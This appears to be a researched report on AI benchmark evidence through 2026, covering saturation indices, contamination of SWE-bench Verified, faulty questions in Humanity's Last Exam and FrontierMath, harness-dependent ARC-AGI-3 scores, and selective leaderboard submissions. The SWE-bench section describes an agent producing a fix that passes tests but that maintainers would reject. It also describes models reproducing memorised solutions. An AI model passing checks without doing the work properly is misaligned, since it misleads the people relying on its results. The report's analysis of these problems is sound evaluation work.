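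| Study | Tools | People | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | 4,867 company developers | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 16 experts on their own projects | Time per task | 19% longer |
| He and colleagues | Tools that came to write 90% of changes | 802 developers at one company | Pull requests per developer | Doubled |
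| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations, up to autonomous agents | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Commits and releases | Up to 180% and 30% more |

Differences in the developers and the tools probably explain most of the gap between the two randomised experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code. By METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, an expert on the project might need at most 12 minutes for such a task. The model would therefore fail half the time on jobs that the developers in METR's trial could finish quickly, and they would still have to read and correct its attempts. A company developer working on less familiar code has more to gain, and can reject a suggested line in a moment.

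By 2026 the models were much better, which is consistent with the more favourable early results of METR's second trial. Another difference is that the later studies counted commits and pull requests instead of timing each task. These counts can rise even if no single task goes faster, because a developer who has three agents working at once may take longer over each task and still finish more tasks in a day.

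### Passing tests and being accepted

More pull requests are useful only if they contain code worth keeping. On SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, models try to fix problems that users reported in real open-source projects, and automatic tests grade the fixes. If a program crashes when it receives an empty list, an agent could stop the crash by copying 40 lines from elsewhere in the project and adding a special case. The tests would pass, but the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, would probably ask the agent to reuse the existing function so that later fixes don't have to be made in both copies.

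METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives code quality and violations of the projects' conventions as reasons. The maintainers also approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents because they could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. Most of the agents also dated from 2025 or earlier.

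*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built around the maintainer's decision. An agent receives a project's code and one reported problem, which it works on alone. The grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The checklist covers whether the change behaves correctly, leaves existing features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

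Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Cognition deliberately chose hard problems, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of everything the model writes. Nor can it show whether models have improved since METR's review, because that review counted only changes that had already passed their tests, while a FrontierCode score also reflects attempts that failed them.

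## What does it mean for a benchmark to be saturated, and which ones were?

Several of the benchmarks that AI companies advertised in 2025 are now saturated, but the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### A definition and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel give ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

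The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance. A test on which specialists score 65% can still distinguish a model that scores 75% from one that scores 90%.

A score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck, and for a score s on n questions it is √(s(1 − s)/n). To calculate their index, Akhtar and colleagues take a benchmark's best score, s₁, and its fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by the standard error of the difference:

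R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n)

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models all have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. The researchers call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9.

On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The study gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

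That standard error is larger than the usual formula would give because the researchers replace n with its square root, treating 500 questions as about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. If n is left at 500, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 1.4 and the index is 0.14, which counts as low. The top models would still be hard to tell apart, since statisticians usually require a gap of about two standard errors.

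The labels therefore depend heavily on a somewhat arbitrary choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their labels, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed.

The index also leaves out the second condition, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark can therefore get a high index while models still fail many of its questions. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its top models score only about 79%, so by the researchers' definition it may have stagnated rather than saturated.

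### Which benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from the reports that AI companies publish with new models. They found high or very high saturation on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Scores on some of the 29 may, like those on LiveBench, have stagnated well below the ceiling.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with 55% of those more than five years old saturated compared with 43% of those less than two years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed many features together. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to tests they use repeatedly, though the study can't show that this is the cause.

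The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller, which lowers the index.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The comparison covers only 24 expert-written and 18 crowdsourced benchmarks, and the crowdsourced ones were older on average.

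Akhtar and colleagues found no clear evidence that benchmarks last longer when their creators keep the test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Many researchers expect one because private questions are less likely to end up in training data. The paper's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is reasonable. Secrecy may still make scores more trustworthy, even if it doesn't help a benchmark distinguish between the best models for longer.

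Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

### Why the best scores bunch together

A simple model of test scores explains why a benchmark stops separating models even while they keep improving. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use it to compare models that took different tests:

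score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is the same as in METR's formula for time horizons, so the score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The slope, α, is large when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can answer most of the others.

Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions and α is 1. In the table, each model is better than the one above it by the same amount.

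| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Correct answers | Gap from the row above, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 99 | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 145 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 174 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 189 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 194 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 197 | 1.0 |

The first step adds 46 correct answers, too many to attribute to luck. The step from 95.3% to 98.2% is an equally large improvement in ability, but it adds only about six correct answers, which luck could easily explain. Detecting it as clearly as the first step would take about 1,700 questions of the same kind. A benchmark three units harder would need only 198 questions, because the same two models would score 50% and 73% on it.

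Comparing two models question by question can reveal somewhat smaller differences, because both answer the same questions. But companies' comparison tables usually give only total scores.

The practical range of benchmark scores can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

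Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model tested only on easy benchmarks can still be compared with one tested only on hard benchmarks, because other models were tested on both. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year.

These numbers give a rough idea of how long a benchmark stays useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5 about 85%. If we ignore lucky guesses, these scores imply a slope of about 2.1 and a score of 95% at an ability of 3.2. The best models should have reached that level a year after GPT-5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached it in about half that time.

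Ho and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number for ability is a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

### Scores on six benchmarks

Six benchmarks were especially prominent in 2025:

- **MMLU** has multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.
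- **GPQA Diamond** has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer with a web search. According to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, specialists score about 65% in their own field and experts from other fields 34%.
- **AIME 2025** is that year's edition of an American mathematics contest, with 30 questions.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields.
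- **FrontierMath** has unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is at research level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Models can run Python code as they work.
- **ARC-AGI-2** has puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

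AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 all came out during 2025, so they have no scores from the start of the year.

*How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects the scores that companies reported in December 2025. Many of the latest figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement that also lists competitors' scores. The FrontierMath scores for Tiers 1 to 3 come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, and an early score for the hardest problems comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-4's GPQA score comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The first ARC-AGI-2 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the latest comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets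 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Benchmark | Before or early in 2025 | Late 2025 | Latest | Set-up | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | — | Over 90% | Not in OpenAI's September 2026 list | Multiple choice | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 93.8% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Multiple choice, latest score at the model's best effort setting | The Decoder, Buntz, OpenAI |
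| AIME 2025 | Not yet held | 100% (GPT-5.2) | Not in OpenAI's September 2026 list | No tools | Buntz, OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not yet released | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Latest score with tools, earlier set-up not specified | Buntz, OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (all models, November 2024) | 40.3% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | About 87% (GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Latest score on a corrected version | Digital Applied, Buntz |
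| FrontierMath Tier 4 | — | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, October) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Latest score on a corrected version | Epoch AI, OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | December score reported by the company, the others by the benchmark's makers | Chollet and colleagues, Buntz, Mowshowitz |

A dash marks a missing figure. Some of the gains are inexact because the set-ups differed. Tools may account for part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam, and correcting FrontierMath raised every model's score but left the rankings much the same. Results can vary even on the same questions. GPT-5 scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond in Akhtar and colleagues' data and 89% in CodeSOTA's list, a gap larger than the spread among the six models in OpenAI's list.

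Those six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about 1.5 standard errors. Applying Akhtar and colleagues' formula to the top five gives an index of 0.93, so GPQA Diamond is very highly saturated. Vals AI, an outside tester, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). The top three models in its results were within 0.75 percentage points of one another, or about one and a half questions.

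By the end of 2025, the top score on AIME 2025 had reached 100%, so no model could improve on it. The test also could not separate closely matched models, because it has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

OpenAI also calls FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated. Of its 43 problems, two are public and the scores cover the other 41, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-6 Astra answered 40 correctly (97.6%) and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 36 (87.8%). With so few problems, this lead of almost ten points is only about 1.7 standard errors, which is not decisive.

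Humanity's Last Exam is the least saturated of the six. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, almost eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1. With 2,500 questions, that gap is more than five standard errors. The three Claude models in OpenAI's list scored much closer together, between 63.6% and 65.0%. GPT-6 Astra leads on all the other benchmarks here that OpenAI lists, which is another reason not to reduce ability to a single number.

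### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

The largest rise in the table was on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers wanted puzzles that people could solve without training but models could not solve from memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that the designers kept only those that at least two people solved.

Every puzzle can meet this standard even if the average person would score well below 100%. For example, if five people tried each puzzle and two of them solved it, the average score would be 40%.

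OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. A public contest with more than 15,000 entries ended that November, and the winning system scored 24% on private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. By early December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A few days later, OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Scaffolds raised scores further. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle. The Decoder considers that score well above human level. Poetiq used the public puzzles, which developers can study in advance, so its score isn't directly comparable with scores on private puzzles.

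On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November, 18 months after o3 scored 3%. The four other models with an ARC-AGI-2 score in OpenAI's September list scored between 89.2% and 92.5%, so the benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones but is of little use for ranking the best.

### Saturated does not mean solved

A saturated benchmark shows that models can do the tasks in it, but not that they can do every task of that kind. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA Diamond but only 25% on the research part of FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, this part has 60 open-ended problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each of which should take an expert at least three to five hours. GPT-5 graded the answers, so the 25% is less certain than a multiple-choice score, but grading errors are unlikely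 to explain such a large difference.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar warning from ARC Prize about ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. The organisation says that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a model has general intelligence, because its closed puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

Models can keep improving after a benchmark is saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference that could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests whether models can carry out scientific work on a computer, they scored 22.4% and 64.6%. The GPQA Diamond scores alone would not have shown most of this improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a further gain of nine points on Terminal-Bench Science in November.

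Combining benchmarks also helps separate the best models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale, scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 in September 2026. But this works only if some of the benchmarks aren't saturated.

New tests are becoming harder to write. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that benchmark designers must now give up at least one of four convenient features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who can do better than the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a new benchmark that gives up the expert advantage. It contains 68 of Erdős's problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, and Lean checks the answers. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved all but one of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, has solved five of the 68, in repeated attempts that cost more than $220,000.

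## Do high benchmark scores hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders have confirmed some of the highest benchmark scores. But they have measured lower scores for released models than the companies announced, and found faulty questions in several well-known tests. The same model can also score very differently depending on the software around it.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. To grade a model's fix, a program runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken working features.

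OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 older problems and remove the faulty ones. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

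In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem calls for a program to recognise Python's type hints. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem, so they reject any solution that uses a different name. In another 26, the tests check for things the problem doesn't mention. One repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the problem describes only one.

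The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit probably contain fewer faults of this kind, since o3 solved them consistently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

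These faults make scores too low, but leaked answers can make them too high. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data. This is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these made up 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

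OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a repair from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 was given the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked for this and people reviewed the published examples.

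The models remembered some repairs, but that does not establish how much of their scores comes from memory, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in discrediting the benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score. But the examples are public and include OpenAI's own model. The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Neither benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

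Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks, but models can still learn a benchmark's style. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think ARC puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention colours, yet its reasoning referred to the colours that the public puzzles use for those numbers. The model had probably seen many similar puzzles in training, which would help it even if every test puzzle was new.

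### Wrong answers in difficult exams

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam had to be hard for AI, so its creators kept only those that leading models got wrong. This filter also favours questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

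In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it may not be a gas.

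According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse's review relied partly on AI, so some of its objections may also be mistaken.

The exam's creators responded by running their own check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for a sample of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between the two checks' estimates therefore depends on how disputed questions are counted. At either rate, a model could lose marks for correct answers. These rates may not apply to the exam's other subjects.

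FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June, after people had gone through the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 and removed 12, or 42% in all. One of the public sample problems, which do not count towards scores, contained a mistake, so Epoch AI had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as written.

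### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models were still below 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%.

The two tests differed in several ways. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power. OpenAI's test had 180 problems, while Epoch AI's had 290.

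The gap probably reflects differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing power, as well as in the problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. Epoch AI had published ten problems as samples and left them out of its test. Even if o3 had solved all ten in December, its other 35 correct answers would have been on problems that should still have been in the larger set, where it solved only 29.

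OpenAI's announcement had included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%, and the higher one got the attention. That score may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but customers could not buy that system. Outside testers found a similar drop on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview had scored 76% at the lower of its two computing settings, but the released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* suggests that changes in the model's design and training data may explain the drop.

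The gap looked worse because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

OpenAI could also see the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, but this set was not ready when OpenAI announced the score. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, according to a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used the problems at all in developing o1 or o3.

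Outsiders can't verify this, but the low score Epoch AI measured is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released version would probably have scored higher than 10%. For the harder Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 solutions, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the other 28.

OpenAI's disputed 25% overstated what the released version of o3 could do, but other companies' released models passed that score within a year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in late 2025 when Epoch AI tested it on the same 290 problems, and Google did not have the access to the solutions that OpenAI had.

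### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player must work out what each action does and how to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for the people who completed that level.

In the standard set-up, every model uses the same basic software. The alternative set-up adapts the software to use features that the model's provider offers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores under both set-ups, and Faisal (2026) reports the other models' scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

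| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up. Gemini 4 Argon is more than 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in that set-up, but the two are almost level in the adapted one.

The difference comes mainly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that after each action by its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts. A model might work out on its fifth move that a red square opens a door, fail to write this down, and have to discover it again on the sixth.

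OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. In the adapted set-up, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much it reasoned. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). With reasoning off, it may have written more of its thinking in the notes, which the software kept.

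François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks it is unfair to use software built specifically for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if testers clearly report them and their cost.

The adapted score is the better guide to what a customer can get from GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, although those conditions disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the non-public games in the standard set-up, so it should be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in that set-up, not its 99.9% in the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI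 for relying on the higher score when it declared that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun.

The high scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have stronger support. Faisal reports that in the contest that ended in late 2026, four teams passed 85% on private puzzles and the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so others can examine and rerun them.

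### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Companies can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking run by LMArena. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula similar to the one for chess ratings turns the votes into scores.

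Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and then choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which could help them train models to suit its voters.

Luck alone gives an advantage to a company that tests many versions. Suppose a company submits 27 identical models and each takes part in 3,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about 6 points, and the luckiest of the 27 will on average score about 13 points too high. This small advantage equals winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it can raise a model several places when the top scores are close.

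LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit several versions. It also argued that testing versions to find the one people like best is a legitimate way to improve a model. This is a reasonable defence if the company then releases that version and new votes determine its rating, because they remove the effect of luck. The defence does not address the complaint that large companies had more opportunities to test than small ones. Singh and several of her colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes competing models, so they also had an interest in the dispute.

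Meta advertised an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules.

### Who marked the Olympiad proofs?

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad each solved five of the six problems. Both scored exactly at the gold threshold, so one point less would have meant silver.

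The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score that its coordinators had given Google DeepMind. OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI could not claim a medal because these graders did not have the official marking guidelines, which the organisers do not publish. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right that the guidelines could matter, since OpenAI had no points to spare. OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians can look for errors.

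Google DeepMind's answers were officially marked, but the organisers said they could not verify how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

MathArena, a project at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, tested publicly available models on the same six problems. It runs its tests soon after a contest, before the questions and solutions can get into training data. For each answer, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose the best one, which human judges with Olympiad experience then graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 31%, or about 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

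The companies had used unreleased models, so this result doesn't contradict their claims. It does show how far the announced results were from what customers could get that July. Google released a faster version of its model in August and rated it at bronze level.

MathArena's result also depended on its scaffold. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems. In their first experiments, they hinted at which method to try for two of the problems. MathArena's low score was therefore not a measure of the best the public model could do. Similarly, an ordinary user would not necessarily have got o3's 25%.

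### Who the testers are and who pays them

Outside testers include non-profit organisations, companies and government bodies, and few of them are fully independent of AI companies. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. xAI also paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025, although Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4, a low result partly because technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems.

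METR said in 2025 that it accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it used free access to their models. LMArena became a company that year and began selling evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

Anyone with enough money can test a released model. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up at the model's highest effort setting. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and in 2025 the developer largely decided what testers could see and publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI gave METR some of the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to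 approve METR's report.

### Testers inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced they would give some outside testers more permanent access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

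OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

These arrangements should make it harder for a company to hide a large gap between its internal evidence and its public claims. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because these testers have no legal powers and get access only if the companies agree. A tester that wants to keep its access may also hesitate to publish harsh criticism.

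In November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.
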